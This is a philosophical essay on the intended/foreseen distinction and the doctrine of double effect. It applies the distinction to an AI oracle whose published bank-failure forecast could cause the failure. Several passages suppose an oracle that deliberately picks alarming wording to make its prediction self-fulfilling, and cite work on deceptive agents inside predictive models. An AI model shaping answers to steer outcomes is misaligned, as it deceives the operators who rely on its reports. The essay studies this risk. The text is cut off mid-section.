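# Does the Difference Between Intended and Foreseen Effects Matter for AI Safety, or Only for Blame?

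## Intended and foreseen effects, and the oracle whose answers people act on

The distinction between intended and foreseen effects comes from moral philosophy and the philosophy of action. An agent intends an effect if it seeks that effect as an end or as a means to its end. A foreseen side effect is one that the agent expects but does not seek. For example, a dentist who drills a tooth foresees the patient's pain but has no use for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a dentist probes and says "tell me where it hurts". She intends the pain as a means, because she uses it to locate the problem. She can intend the pain and still be sorry about it, so intending an effect does not require liking it or bearing anyone ill will.

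Philosophers have long argued about whether the difference between intended and foreseen effects bears on what people may do, mostly in cases of killing in self-defence, medicine and war. AI safety researchers, who try to prevent serious harm from AI systems, face the related question of whether it matters if a system was aiming at the harm it caused.

### Two bombers

Discussions of intended and foreseen effects usually start with two bomber pilots. The best-known version comes from Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, in a passage that appears in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*. Both pilots want to help win a war. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children in it to terrorize the enemy population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant to deprive the enemy of weapons. He knows his bombs will also kill the children in the school next door, but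 after much worry he has concluded that the enemy's loss of the plant outweighs their deaths. The deaths are a means to victory for Terror Bomber but an expected side effect for Strategic Bomber.

In Bratman's version the pilots aim at different buildings, so one could say that they do different things. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, removes that difference. Both of his bombers attack the same military facility, next to a children's hospital. They make the same movements, kill the same children and win the same war. One wants to destroy the facility, while the other bombs it only because that is the best way to make an explosion large enough to destroy the hospital. Any moral difference between them must come from what each is trying to do.

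### The doctrine of double effect

Many people think there is such a difference, and the doctrine of double effect is the traditional account of it. According to the doctrine, a proportionate harm may be permissible as a side effect though it would be wrong as an intended means. The idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker provided that she intends to save her own life and not to kill. He added that more violence than the defence needs makes the act unlawful. Joseph Mangan, writing in 1949, set out four conditions, all of which an act with one good and one bad effect has to meet:

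1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, reduces these conditions to two: the good must be proportionate to the bad, and the agent must not intend the bad as a means to the good. Terror Bomber fails the second condition, while Strategic Bomber meets it but must still meet the first.

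People who invoke the doctrine often forget its proportionality requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a physician who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. It would be no defence that the physician foresaw the death but did not intend it. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require agents to look for less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer, a theorist of just war, argued that soldiers must accept extra risk to themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce harm to others. If Strategic Bomber could hit the plant at night, when the school is empty, but flies by day because it is more comfortable, the doctrine does not excuse him.

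Traditional Catholic applications of the doctrine of double effect never permit killing the innocent as a means. Under a weaker secular version, a reason that justifies causing a harm as a side effect might not justify causing it as a means.

McMahan reports that until about forty years before he wrote, most moral philosophers agreed that intention can affect whether an act is permissible. As an editor of the journal *Ethics* between 2000 and 2007, he read submissions by younger philosophers who dismissed the doctrine of double effect in a footnote. He thinks the arguments behind this change are weaker than their reputation suggests.

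The dispute depends on the distinction between permissibility and blame, which ordinary speech tends to blur. Permissibility concerns whether someone may do an act, while blame is a judgement on the agent for the reasons on which it acted. Thomson uses excuses to separate the two. A person with an excuse did something he ought not to have done, but is less at fault for it, or not at fault at all. In one of her cases, a villain injects a driver with a drug that makes him temporarily crazy, and the driver tries to run someone down. The driver's act is impermissible, but he is not to blame for it.

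### An oracle and a bank

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed the idea in *Thinking inside the box* as a way to use a very capable system without letting it act directly on the world. An operator is a person who puts questions to an oracle and acts on its answers. An oracle has far fewer ways to do damage because it doesn't move money or send orders, and the operator decides what to do with each answer.

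The weak point is that even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers, as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) observe in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. Suppose a newspaper editor asks an oracle whether a certain bank will fail. The oracle answers that it will, and the editor prints the answer. Some readers withdraw their savings, other depositors see the queue and join it, and the bank closes because it cannot pay everyone at once. It would have survived if the editor had not printed the forecast.

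This story adapts an example from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), but the plot predates AI. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton describes the fictional Last National Bank, which is still solvent on a Wednesday in 1932 when enough depositors come to believe a rumour that it is insolvent. Their belief makes it insolvent by the end of the next day. Predictions about people can change what people do, unlike predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which Merton notes do not influence its orbit.

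*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) traces the process step by step in a bank run. One depositor believes that the bank is insolvent and withdraws her money. Her withdrawal leads a second depositor to believe the same and withdraw too. The third now has two withdrawals as evidence, and the accumulated withdrawals make the bank insolvent. To distinguish this from an ordinary correct prediction, we can ask whether the outcome would have changed if the belief had been different. This bank would have survived if its depositors had thought it sound, whereas a bank that is already ruined fails whatever they think.

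Biggs's definition also requires that at least some of those involved misread what is happening and take the collapse as proof that the bank was unsound from the start. That condition looks too strict for forecasts by a trusted source. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, the legal scholar Saul Levmore (2026) imagines the Federal Reserve predicting a recession, which leads entrepreneurs to build fewer factories and makes the recession more likely. He points out that a rational entrepreneur holds back even if she understands the mechanism perfectly, because she expects others to believe the forecast. Depositors are in the same position. A self-fulfilling forecast is therefore best understood as one that helps bring about what it predicts when people act on it, whether or not anybody misunderstands what is happening.

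Some experimental evidence suggests that people shift their choices towards an AI's predictions even when those predictions have no special merit. In one of the studies in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants faced the same choice in each of five rounds, and after each round they learned the AI's prediction, their own choice and the outcome. The AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants changed their behaviour, while its prediction policy stayed the same. This laboratory effect is far smaller than a bank run, but it shows that a forecaster's record can improve without any gain in insight, and anyone who looked only at the record would credit the AI.

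Suppose the oracle had answered that the bank was sound, the editor had printed that, and the depositors had left their money where it was. That forecast would also have been correct. A consistent answer is a forecast that is correct given the effect of its own publication, and the bank question can have more than one. The oracle can't use accuracy to choose between them, since either would come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke write that in the worst questions for an oracle, it is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes, however, that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves rather than come true, because they are asking in order to avert the trouble.

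### What the oracle might have been doing

To ask whether the oracle intended the bank to fail, we need a definition of "intend" that doesn't depend on what, if anything, the machine feels. Ward and colleagues say that an agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose its policy over an alternative. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains that the test is to suppose the outcome were guaranteed. If some alternative policy would then suit the agent equally well, the agent intended the outcome.

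The test requires an alternative action, which here can be a different wording of the same answer. Suppose the oracle can announce the bank's failure in dry terms that depositors will ignore or in alarming terms that will start a run, and it picks the alarming terms. If the dry wording would have served the oracle just as well had the bank been going to fail anyway, then the oracle chose the alarming wording to bring about the failure, and so intended it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* warns of this possibility in an oracle that is built to give the answer most likely to come true and is free to choose its phrasing. Such an oracle can intend the failure without any ill will toward the bank, because the failure can be a means to a correct forecast, much as the pain was a means to the dentist's diagnosis.

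An oracle that merely foresaw the failure would have a model of the world in which printing the forecast leads to withdrawals and withdrawals lead to collapse. It would use that model to predict what will happen, but would not choose its answer in order to cause the collapse. For example, it might report the first consistent answer its search found, which on this question happened to be the failure.

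The oracle may also not have represented the effect. Perhaps it learned from old balance sheets, matched this one to those of banks that had failed, and contained no representation of newspaper readers. A small-scale experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke comes close to this case. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, giving it feedback only in rounds where nobody saw its answer. Its only input was a label for the company. In rounds where people did see the answer, the company's profit was 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6, and for which the network predicted 6, earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when nobody read its answers and stayed above zero when people did. Because the network had no information about investors, it could not have foreseen or intended its effect on the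 companies.

The bank may close in all three cases, and the printed forecast may be word for word the same. The training method doesn't reveal which kind of oracle the editor has either. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list several things that a large language model, a system trained to predict text, could turn out to be on the inside, including a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world, an agent maximizing its long-run predictive accuracy, and a deceptive agent trying to gain power. They assume that a model that is "just trying to predict" makes each output the best prediction it can, and does not shape early outputs to make later ones easier. This is a substantial assumption, and it does not obviously exclude a single forecast that makes itself true. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues more generally that many policies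 fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. It treats blindness to consequences as a common element in what makes an oracle safe.

### Three questions in one word

Whether the difference between these oracles "matters" depends on which of three questions one is asking.

One question is whether the agent may do the act at all, which is a question of permissibility. In the bank story, it applies most clearly to the editor's decision to print the forecast. He has to decide before he prints, and the considerations include the state of the bank, the savings of people who read the paper late, and whether he could take the forecast to a regulator first.

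The distinction also matters for blame. We would judge an editor who printed the forecast to warn savers differently from one who printed it because he had bet against the bank's shares, even if the front pages were identical. It is less clear who should be held responsible when the forecast comes from an oracle. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) places responsibility on the manufacturer, and suggests holding manufacturers to a higher standard if their agents cause harm intentionally than if the agents cause it negligently or by accident.

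The remaining question is what harm to expect from the next forecast about the next bank. Someone could settle whether the editor was allowed to print and whether anyone deserves blame, and still have no idea how much harm to expect. An engineer deciding whether to leave the oracle running needs the answer to this question most.

Thomson and the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon hold that an agent's intention does not determine whether an act is permissible, only how the agent should be judged. Others hold that intention matters for safety, because a system that aims at an effect will find new ways to produce it when conditions change, whereas a side effect may stop occurring. A third view is that a lack of intent provides very little protection, because a system can do grave harm without aiming to.

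## The case that intention matters for blame and not for permissibility

Thomson attacks the doctrine of double effect in a digression from a paper about killing in self-defence. She has already argued that you may kill a driver who is about to run you down if that is how you save your life, whether he is acting out of hatred or because he has been drugged. His fault makes no difference to whether you may kill him. She suspects that moral theorists overrate fault in many other places, and she thinks the doctrine of double effect is one of them.

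### The pilot who asks for advice

A pilot fighting a just war has orders to bomb a place that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and he asks us whether he may. Thomson observes that if double effect is correct, we should tell him that it depends on whether he would be aiming at the factory or at the children. She calls this a "queer performance", since we would be telling him to examine his own intentions when he asked about a target.

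McMahan replies that defenders of double effect have never told people to decide what they may do by inspecting their intentions. A conscientious pilot usually has no settled intention until he knows whether the bombing is permissible, so he would have none to inspect. But a terror bomber already knows why he wants to drop the bombs, and he may be asking whether it is permissible to drop them for that reason. Thomson and her opponents agree that terrorizing the enemy cannot justify killing children, so we can tell him no, and there is nothing odd about that answer.

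This removes much of the oddness, but the terror bomber can accept that he may not bomb for the sake of terror and ask again whether he may drop the bombs. McMahan has to tell him to drop them for the other reason or not at all, and that advice is useful only if people can change the reasons for which they act.

People do sometimes need to look inward, however. Holton (2017), in *We don't torture*, points out that temptation corrupts judgement, so someone who considers a tempting act on its merits will usually find grounds for an exception. Such a person does better to keep an earlier resolution, such as never to torture, and he has to know what he is intentionally doing to know whether he is keeping it. Holton's example is the Bush administration, which reopened the question of torture after 2001. Its lawyers ended up defining physical torture as requiring pain like that of death or organ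 failure. Holton adds that this need to look inward undercuts Thomson's argument without re-establishing double effect, since a person who behaves well and never consults a resolution has done nothing wrong.

### Alfred and the doctor

In Thomson's second case, Alfred wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he believes is poison to give her, but it is in fact the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks it obvious that he may give it to her, because she needs it to live.

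Thomson sees a difficulty in saying that Alfred may give his wife the stuff but may not give it to her to kill her. If he gives it to her at all, he will in fact be giving it to her to kill her. Some philosophers hold that you may not do one thing if doing it would in fact involve doing another that you may not do. On that principle, if Alfred may not give her the stuff to kill her, he may not give it to her at all, and she will die without it. Thomson doesn't commit herself to the principle, but she says that anyone who holds it must accept that Alfred may do both.

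She draws two theses from the case:

- **Irrelevance of intention to permissibility:** whether a person may do something does not depend on the intention with which he would do it.
- **Irrelevance of fault to permissibility:** whether a person may do something does not depend on whether he would be at fault in doing it.

Thomson uses the thesis about fault to explain the one about intention, because she thinks an agent's intention matters morally only insofar as it puts the agent at fault. The drugged driver acts wrongly without being at fault, while Alfred is gravely at fault but does nothing wrong. In a footnote she concedes that double effect can be defended if it is read as a principle about fault, but on that reading it is no longer a principle about what people may do.

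McMahan objects that Alfred has a false belief as well as a bad intention. Suppose that Alfred loved his wife and reasonably believed the stuff was poison. Thomson would still have to say that he may give it to her, since on her view permissibility depends on the facts rather than his beliefs. Most philosophers distinguish what is permissible given the facts from what is permissible given the agent's evidence or beliefs. Alfred may give his wife the cure in the first sense but not in the others, whatever he intends. The bank story raises the same problem. Imagine that the editor thinks the forecast is false and prints it to ruin the bank, but the bank is in fact insolvent and his story brings in the regulator before more savers pay in. Even setting aside his spite, whether he was allowed to print it depends on which sense of "allowed" we mean.

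Suppose the cure is so rare and expensive that Alfred has no duty to give it up. McMahan also thinks that we should then encourage him to give it to his wife in the belief that he is murdering her, although he would be acting impermissibly. Thomson had said that people who think the act is impermissible should be ashamed even of wanting him to do it. McMahan answers that each of us is morally responsible mainly for our own intentions, and has little moral reason to prevent someone else's bad intention when it does no harm.

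Thomson's *Physician-Assisted Suicide* (1999) gives a later case without the false belief, which Scanlon retells in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000). A patient is fatally ill and in great pain. The only drug that will relieve the pain will also kill him, and he wants it. His doctor dislikes him and gives him the drug, relishing the thought of his death. Thomson considers the doctor's motive a serious moral fault, but she denies that it makes giving the drug impermissible or that the patient ought to wait for a doctor with better intentions. She says people who disagree have failed to separate whether someone may do a thing from whether doing it shows that person to be bad.

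The doctor is a better example than Alfred because she knows exactly what the drug will do. But as Scanlon notes, an earlier death may not be bad for this patient, and if it isn't, the doctrine of double effect doesn't forbid her to intend it. He therefore returns to an example from war. A commander describes to the prime minister a raid that will destroy a munitions plant and kill civilians, whose deaths will probably weaken public support for the war. The commander asks whether the raid is permissible. It would be absurd for the prime minister to answer that it depends on which of these effects the commander would be aiming at. This example is the best test of the doctrine of the three because the deaths are clearly bad and nobody has made a mistake.

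Scanlon is less sure about the other half of Thomson's view, that the distinction matters for judging the agent. We think badly of the hostile doctor because her ultimate end is to be rid of a man she dislikes. But Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber have the same ultimate end, to win the war, and both are willing to see children die for it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett had pointed out that it isn't clear why adopting a harm as a means should reflect worse on someone than accepting it as a side effect. If he is right, the difference between means and side effects may matter less for blame than the usual slogan implies.

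### What the thesis compares

Thomson's thesis is limited to acts that have the same effects and differ only in what the agent is aiming at. Frances Kamm, another critic of double effect, has imagined a nation that wants to kill civilians but does so only where it can also destroy a legitimate target important enough to justify those deaths. It drops the same bombs on the same days as a well-meaning nation would, and kills the same people. Thomson's thesis implies that if the well-meaning nation may drop these bombs, so may the other. It implies nothing about a nation whose wish to kill civilians leads it to bomb more often or to look for targets near schools.

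Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, provides terms for stating this restriction. A consideration matters derivatively if it matters only because of something else. For example, a person's vicious character may matter only because it indicates a risk to others. Thomson's thesis is that intention matters to permissibility only derivatively, if at all. She can therefore accept that intention has what Scanlon calls predictive significance, meaning that it affects what is likely to happen.

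Scanlon describes another way intention can matter derivatively, which depends on what people have assumed about each other. Suppose you tell a close friend your strategy for winning an election, and she doesn't mention that she plans to run for the same post. It is wrong of her to let you go on talking. Her intention matters because you would not have confided in her if you had known about it. McMahan mentions a simpler exception, in which someone has promised to act only with a certain intention. Such examples are compatible with Thomson's thesis, because the wrong lies in the deception or the broken promise.

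### Scanlon's diagnosis

If intention is irrelevant to permissibility, we need to explain why so many thoughtful people have believed otherwise. Scanlon gives their side some of its best examples. In one, six patients have the same disease, and there is enough medicine either for five of them or for the sixth, whose case is more advanced. Everyone agrees that the hospital may treat the five. In a second version, the sixth still needs the medicine, but the five need organs, and his will save them if the hospital lets him die. Everyone Scanlon asked thought that the hospital may not withhold the medicine. In both versions the staff withhold a drug, one person dies and five live. The obvious difference is that his death is a side effect in the first version and a means in the second.

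Scanlon thinks that this explanation mixes up two uses of a moral principle. People use principles prospectively, to decide what to do, and retrospectively, to criticise how someone decided. Suppose I break a promise for profit. Looking back, you can fairly say that I was wrong to treat my own profit as a sufficient reason. But if I had asked you beforehand why I should keep the promise, you would have said that I had promised, not that I would be acting for profit. The promise makes the act wrong, and my reason for breaking it shows what was wrong with my deliberation. *The Illusory Appeal of Double Effect* (2008), the opening chapter of Scanlon's book *Moral Dimensions*, presents the same distinction as one between a "deliberative" and a "critical" question. Lillehammer's *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (2010) summarises the diagnosis, which is that double effect looks attractive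 because people answer the critical question and think they have answered the deliberative one.

On Scanlon's account, the hospital has a duty to treat the sixth patient. Other patients' need for the same medicine justifies an exception to that duty, but their need for his organs does not. If it did, his body would be a resource on which everyone had an equal claim, and Scanlon thinks that anyone could reasonably reject a principle with that implication. (On his general theory, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject.) The staff who let him die for his organs do intend his death, but their act is wrong because they owed him the medicine and had no adequate reason to withhold it.

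The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that defenders of double effect are confusing criticism of the agent's deliberation with criticism of the act. If they were, their verdicts on acts should follow the quality of the deliberation. He compares agents who deliberate badly and cause a merely foreseen harm with agents who deliberate less badly and intend one. For example, one pilot bombs a munitions plant without considering the children next door, although their deaths happen to be proportionate. Another agonizes for weeks and reluctantly decides that killing the children is the only way to end the war. The first pilot's reasoning is arguably worse, yet a defender of double effect will still say that the second pilot's act is the impermissible one. So something other than the quality of the reasoning must explain the verdict. This looks like a good objection to Scanlon's account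 of why the doctrine appeals to people, though it does not show that the doctrine is true.

### Condemning terror bombing without mentioning intention

Scanlon shares the common view that terror bombing is wrong and that strategic bombing sometimes is not, so he needs a way to separate them that doesn't rely on intention. He proposes that war creates a limited exception to the ban on killing. One may use deadly force if a military objective justifies it, if one takes care to minimize civilian casualties, and if the expected casualties are proportional to the importance of the objective. A munitions plant counts as a military objective, but civilians do not, even if killing them would shorten the war. A raid that only kills civilians is therefore impermissible whatever the pilots intend. A raid that destroys the plant and also demoralizes the public is permissible exactly when it would be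 permissible without the demoralizing effect.

Thomson is less confident about terror bombing. Suppose a pilot bombs a place containing a factory and a hospital, and the enemy sues for peace because children died, not because it lost munitions. She finds it hard to believe that the bombing is impermissible because peace came about this way. She suggests that terror bombing may be wrong only because it is usually, or even always, unnecessary. McMahan draws the uncomfortable conclusion that Thomson would have to permit it if it were necessary, or just a little more effective than the alternative.

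McMahan argues against Scanlon with the case of an "eliminationist bomber." The enemy state holds regular referendums on its unjust war and will surrender automatically if support falls below a threshold. The bomber kills enough civilian supporters of the war to make that happen. He creates no terror and coerces nobody. McMahan argues that military advantage has no value in itself and justifies killing only because it leads to a just victory. If killing can be justified when it accompanies a step toward victory that has no value in itself, he sees no reason why it should stop being justified when it brings victory directly, without that step. Yet most people would condemn this bomber.

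Scanlon's principle, as he states it, does condemn the bomber who kills civilian voters, since they are not a military objective. But McMahan has shown that the principle lacks an explanation of why a destroyed factory can justify deaths and a lost referendum cannot, when both matter only because they end the war. Defenders of double effect can answer that the voters' deaths are the bomber's means. McMahan also reports a counterexample from Lippert-Rasmussen, in which a bomber deliberately kills civilians to demoralize enemy soldiers, who then desert in large numbers. Their desertion is a military advantage, so Scanlon's principle seems to permit the killings.

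Scanlon wrote in 2000 that even if he was right about these cases, it did not follow that an agent's intention never makes an act wrong. Showing that it never does would take "a more general argument", and he thought it unclear whether one could succeed. He offered a strategy for explaining hard cases and left open how useful it would be in general.

### Whether people can choose their reasons

*Moral Dimensions* adds an argument that looks more general. According to Scanlon, permissibility concerns which of the available options one may choose, so it applies only to alternatives that a competent agent can choose between. People can choose what to do but not what to see as a reason. He imagines a woman who hates a man in mortal danger and would be happy to see him die. She rescues him anyway, because his heir is her political rival and would spend the inheritance on campaigning. A defender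 of double effect might say that she ought to rescue him for the right reason. Scanlon answers that she can't simply decide to care about him, so the only question is whether she may rescue him with the motives she has, and plainly she may.

McMahan thinks that the example does not count against the doctrine of double effect, which forbids wrongful intentions but does not require admirable ones. Wanting to limit a rival's campaign funds is not wrong, just as it is not wrong to refrain from theft merely to stay out of prison.

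McMahan also argues that Scanlon's premise has an absurd consequence. Imagine a man who could easily save a stranger's life but would gain nothing by it. Her need is his only reason to save her, and he is indifferent to it. If he can't choose to see her need as a reason, and can't act without some reason, then he can't choose to save her. Scanlon's premise would then imply that he may permissibly let her die. McMahan allows that he may have misunderstood the view, because Scanlon distinguishes between choosing a reason and deciding whether something is a reason, and McMahan cannot see why only choosing should bear on permissibility. We expect people to think harder until they see what matters, and we condemn them when they don't.

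Lillehammer raises two more problems. First, a person who judges two aims equally reasonable seems able to choose between them. Second, we judge that there is reason to adopt our means, just as we do with our ends. If we can't choose anything that depends on such judgements, we can't choose our means either, and no act that anyone performs as a means could be impermissible. Scanlon sometimes limits his claim to "ultimate" reasons, but Lillehammer complains that he does not explain the limit. This argument has fared worst of those on Thomson's and Scanlon's side.

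### Victims, and the right not to be used

The dispute so far has been about agents, but Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defends double effect from the victim's side. An agent who harms someone as a means presumes that the victim is available for his purposes, and Quinn thinks this presumption makes the act harder to justify than the harm alone would. His version of the doctrine covers any choice to affect a person intentionally where that will harm her, even if the agent doesn't strictly intend the harm. He widened it to deal with the problem of closeness, which is the difficulty of saying when a harm is near enough to what someone intends to count as intended. McMahan takes from Quinn the idea that people's rights protect them more strongly against intended harm than against merely foreseen harm.

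Thomson's paper directly challenges this. You are a workman on a subway track with a train coming. In one version, you pull another workman out of an alcove into the train's path and take his place. In another, you force your way into the alcove and crush him. In the third, there is no alcove, and you shove him in front of the train to stop it. You use him only in the third version, yet Thomson sees no difference in how bad the three acts are. Somebody who crushes a man as if he were not there shows him no more respect than somebody who uses him. Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, adds that people can have the reasons Quinn objects to even when they perform acts that double effect is supposed to permit. A pilot could fly the justified raid on the factory for the sake of the deaths it would cause. On Quinn's account his act would be wrong, so the account cannot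 simply permit the raid.

Kamm denies that the terror bomber's victims have a right that he refrain merely to keep his bad intention from leading to the bombing. She says they "can point to no grounds affecting them" as reasons against the act, since another pilot might permissibly have dropped the same bombs on them.

McMahan answers with a case he calls the Altruistic Killer. An enemy is about to murder an innocent man. You could stop the murder only by firing a gun whose recoil will break several of your bones, an injury serious enough that you have no duty to intervene. You are altruistic and would normally accept the broken bones, but you know that this man's organs would save several other people, so you decide to let him die. Then you realize that the murderer might damage the organs, so you shoot the innocent man in the head yourself, breaking your bones in the process.

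The murderer's intended victim would have died at the same moment anyway, so he too cannot cite any effect on him as a reason why you should not shoot. Yet most people think that you may leave him to his murderer but may not kill him. Kamm and Thomson both hold that killing is in many cases worse than letting die, so they need to be able to defend this judgment. McMahan asks why, if they can appeal to the fact that you kill rather than merely allow a death, his side may not appeal to the bomber's intention. One possible answer is that being killed by someone is something that happens to the victim, whereas the killer's purpose is not. Even so, Kamm's argument needs repair, because as stated it would permit the shooting. The case does not challenge philosophers who see no moral difference between killing and letting die.

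### The Loop case

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think she may turn the trolley but may not push a large man in front of it to stop it. Double effect explains both judgements, because the death is a side effect when she turns the trolley and a means when she pushes the man.

Thomson's Loop case puts this explanation in doubt. In this case, the side track curves back to the main track behind the five, so the trolley would kill them from the other direction if the one person's body did not stop it. The bystander's only reason to turn the trolley is that it will hit that person. Thomson thinks the bystander may still turn it, since a few extra yards of track cannot make a major moral difference, and Scanlon agrees. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*,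 considers the case particularly significant because it casts doubt on the intuitively plausible doctrine of double effect. Kamm argues that the bystander does not intend the collision. On her view, a person can do something only because it will have a certain effect and still not intend that effect. McMahan believes that Michael Otsuka has decisively refuted her.

McMahan has never shared Thomson's intuition about the Loop, and he adds a detail to show why. After turning the trolley, the bystander finds that she has time to free the man on the side track. She would obviously have to free him in the original problem, but in the Loop she needs him to stay where he is. If she refuses to let him go, it is hard to see how she differs from someone who pushes a man into the trolley's path. And if she would have to free him, McMahan doubts that she was entitled to send the trolley towards him.

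The Loop can't settle the dispute, because the two sides judge it differently. It also raises difficulties for philosophers who appeal to it. In 2000 Scanlon considered a general rule that, apart from self-defence, the benefits to others of a person's death can never justify an exception to the ban on killing. He admitted that the Loop made such a rule hard to formulate, since the one man's death there is what benefits the five. In 2008 Thomson changed her mind about the original trolley problem and argued that the bystander may not turn the trolley even there. If that is right, she can no longer argue that turning it in the Loop must be permissible because it is permissible in the original.

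### Harm as an end

Most of these examples concern harm as a means. Lillehammer thinks that critics of double effect have neglected people who want the harm for its own sake. Suppose I tell your friends, in front of you, that the judges threw you out of a talent competition in the first round and turned away in disgust. It is true, it would have come out eventually, and you would have admitted it if asked, but I say it only to humiliate you. Lillehammer thinks that this is wrong because of my reason for doing it, and that anyone who recognises the act as deliberate humiliation needs no deeper explanation of why it is wrong.

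Scanlon could reply that my reason shows I am likely to bully you again, or that the real wrong is taking advantage of someone's vulnerability. He could also say that my reason makes the act worse without making it impermissible. Lillehammer rejects all three replies. He says the intention is part of what makes the act the kind of act it is, so there is no separate act that the intention makes better or worse.

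The case has force, but it is a poor test of Thomson's thesis because the intended and unintended versions don't have equal effects. Humiliation hurts largely because the victim and the onlookers can see that somebody meant it, so a tactless friend who blurted out the same story would probably cause less pain. Lillehammer tries to remove this difference by supposing that you are so used to my bullying that you no longer care. It then becomes easier to think that my remark was contemptible and harder to be sure that it was impermissible. His other example is a punitive bomber, who kills civilians simply to exterminate them. He thinks it reasonable to condemn this bomber even if terror bombing and strategic bombing with the same effects are morally equivalent. So refuting double effect for harm intended as a means would not settle whether it holds for harm intended as an end. But Thomson's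 hostile doctor relishes her patient's death for its own sake, and it still seems permissible for her to give him the drug.

### How much of the case is left

Markoč agrees with Thomson that intention is irrelevant to permissibility and defends that view at book length, which makes his criticism of the arguments for it useful. He finds the best-known ones flawed, including the arguments that it is odd to consult one's own intentions, that the opposite view confuses moral categories, and that people cannot choose their intentions. He thinks the strongest evidence for the thesis is that nobody has found a satisfactory justification for the opposite view. Scanlon made the same complaint in 2000, writing that he knew of no satisfying theoretical explanation of why the difference between intended and foreseen consequences should matter morally.

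McMahan replies that the doctrine is justified because it fits our convictions. It gives one simple explanation of why we distinguish just war from terrorism and turning a trolley from pushing a man, whereas Scanlon needs a different exception for each case. But he concedes that if he were designing morality from scratch, it might not occur to him to make intention relevant to permissibility. Philosophers still defend the doctrine, and a recent example is Moschella's *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2023).

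The prime minister's question seems to be the strongest remaining support for Thomson's and Scanlon's view. When the plan, the deaths and the benefits are all fixed, it is hard to see how the commander's private aim could add to the case against the raid. This supports their view for acts whose effects really are equal, but does not prove it.

### Whether an oracle's answer can be permissible

All the agents in these examples are adults who can weigh moral reasons, which an oracle may be unable to do. Scanlon applies permissibility only to alternatives that a competent agent can choose between, and an oracle could satisfy the definition of intention used in AI research without being competent in this sense. It might pick the alarming wording because it will make the bank fail, yet be unable to consider whether it ought to. We could write a rule against answers that start bank runs, but such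 a rule would guide the people who train the oracle. Unless an oracle can recognise and respond to moral reasons, it is clearer to call its answers harmful or harmless, rather than permissible or impermissible, and to ask what its builders and operators may do.

Thomson thinks we may defend ourselves against a threat that is not at fault. She remarks that if a piano falls off a roof and kills a man, it is correct to say that the piano killed him, although pianos commit no acts of aggression. She also imagines a villain pushing a fat man off a cliff towards you as you lie on your deck. You can save yourself by shifting your awning, which will send him to his death on the road below. She thinks you may do this, although he is doing nothing except falling. If we may defend ourselves against a blameless person at the cost of his life, an engineer surely doesn't have to find an oracle at fault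 before switching it off.

Scanlon's remarks about confidences also apply to the builders. The editor consults the oracle on the understanding that it reports what it expects to happen. If its makers know that it words its answers to bring about certain outcomes, and they sell it to him as a mere source of information, they wrong him much as the friend with secret political plans wrongs the candidate. The oracle's aim matters here because of what the editor was led to believe.

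An engineer also cannot use Thomson's thesis as an excuse to ignore what the oracle is aiming at, because Thomson's complaint was about agents looking inward at their own intentions, as her pilot would. The oracle's aim is a fact about the system in front of the engineer, like the condition of a bridge, so she can take it into account without the queerness that Thomson complained of.

How much weight she should give it is a separate question. Even McMahan, who thinks that intention affects permissibility, tells third parties to look mainly at the harm. Given a choice between saving 100 people from being maliciously pushed over a cliff and saving 101 others from accidentally stumbling off one, he would save the 101. He would even prevent 100 accidental deaths and one broken leg rather than 100 murders. But he attaches the condition that the murderer will afterwards be locked up and unable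 to hurt anyone else, and an oracle that stays in service after the first bank has failed does not meet that condition.

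## The case that intended effects are more dangerous because they are pursued robustly

An oracle that stays in service will get new questions about new banks, so its engineer wants to know whether it is likely to cause the same harm again. According to one argument, that depends on what the system was aiming at. An agent that aims at an effect will look for another way to produce it when the first way is blocked. Robust pursuit means changing one's conduct as circumstances change so that a given effect still comes about. An agent does not pursue a side effect this way, so the effect lasts only as long as the conditions that happen to produce it.

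The argument draws on chapter 10 of Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which made the two bombers famous. In a passage that The Information Philosopher reproduces, Bratman says he is mainly interested in the commonsense psychology behind double effect rather than the moral principle. This makes his account useful to engineers, who can apply a claim about how agents behave without first settling what agents are morally permitted to do.

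### What an intention does that an expectation does not

Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber both expect the children to die. Bratman identifies three roles that Terror Bomber's intention plays and Strategic Bomber's expectation does not.

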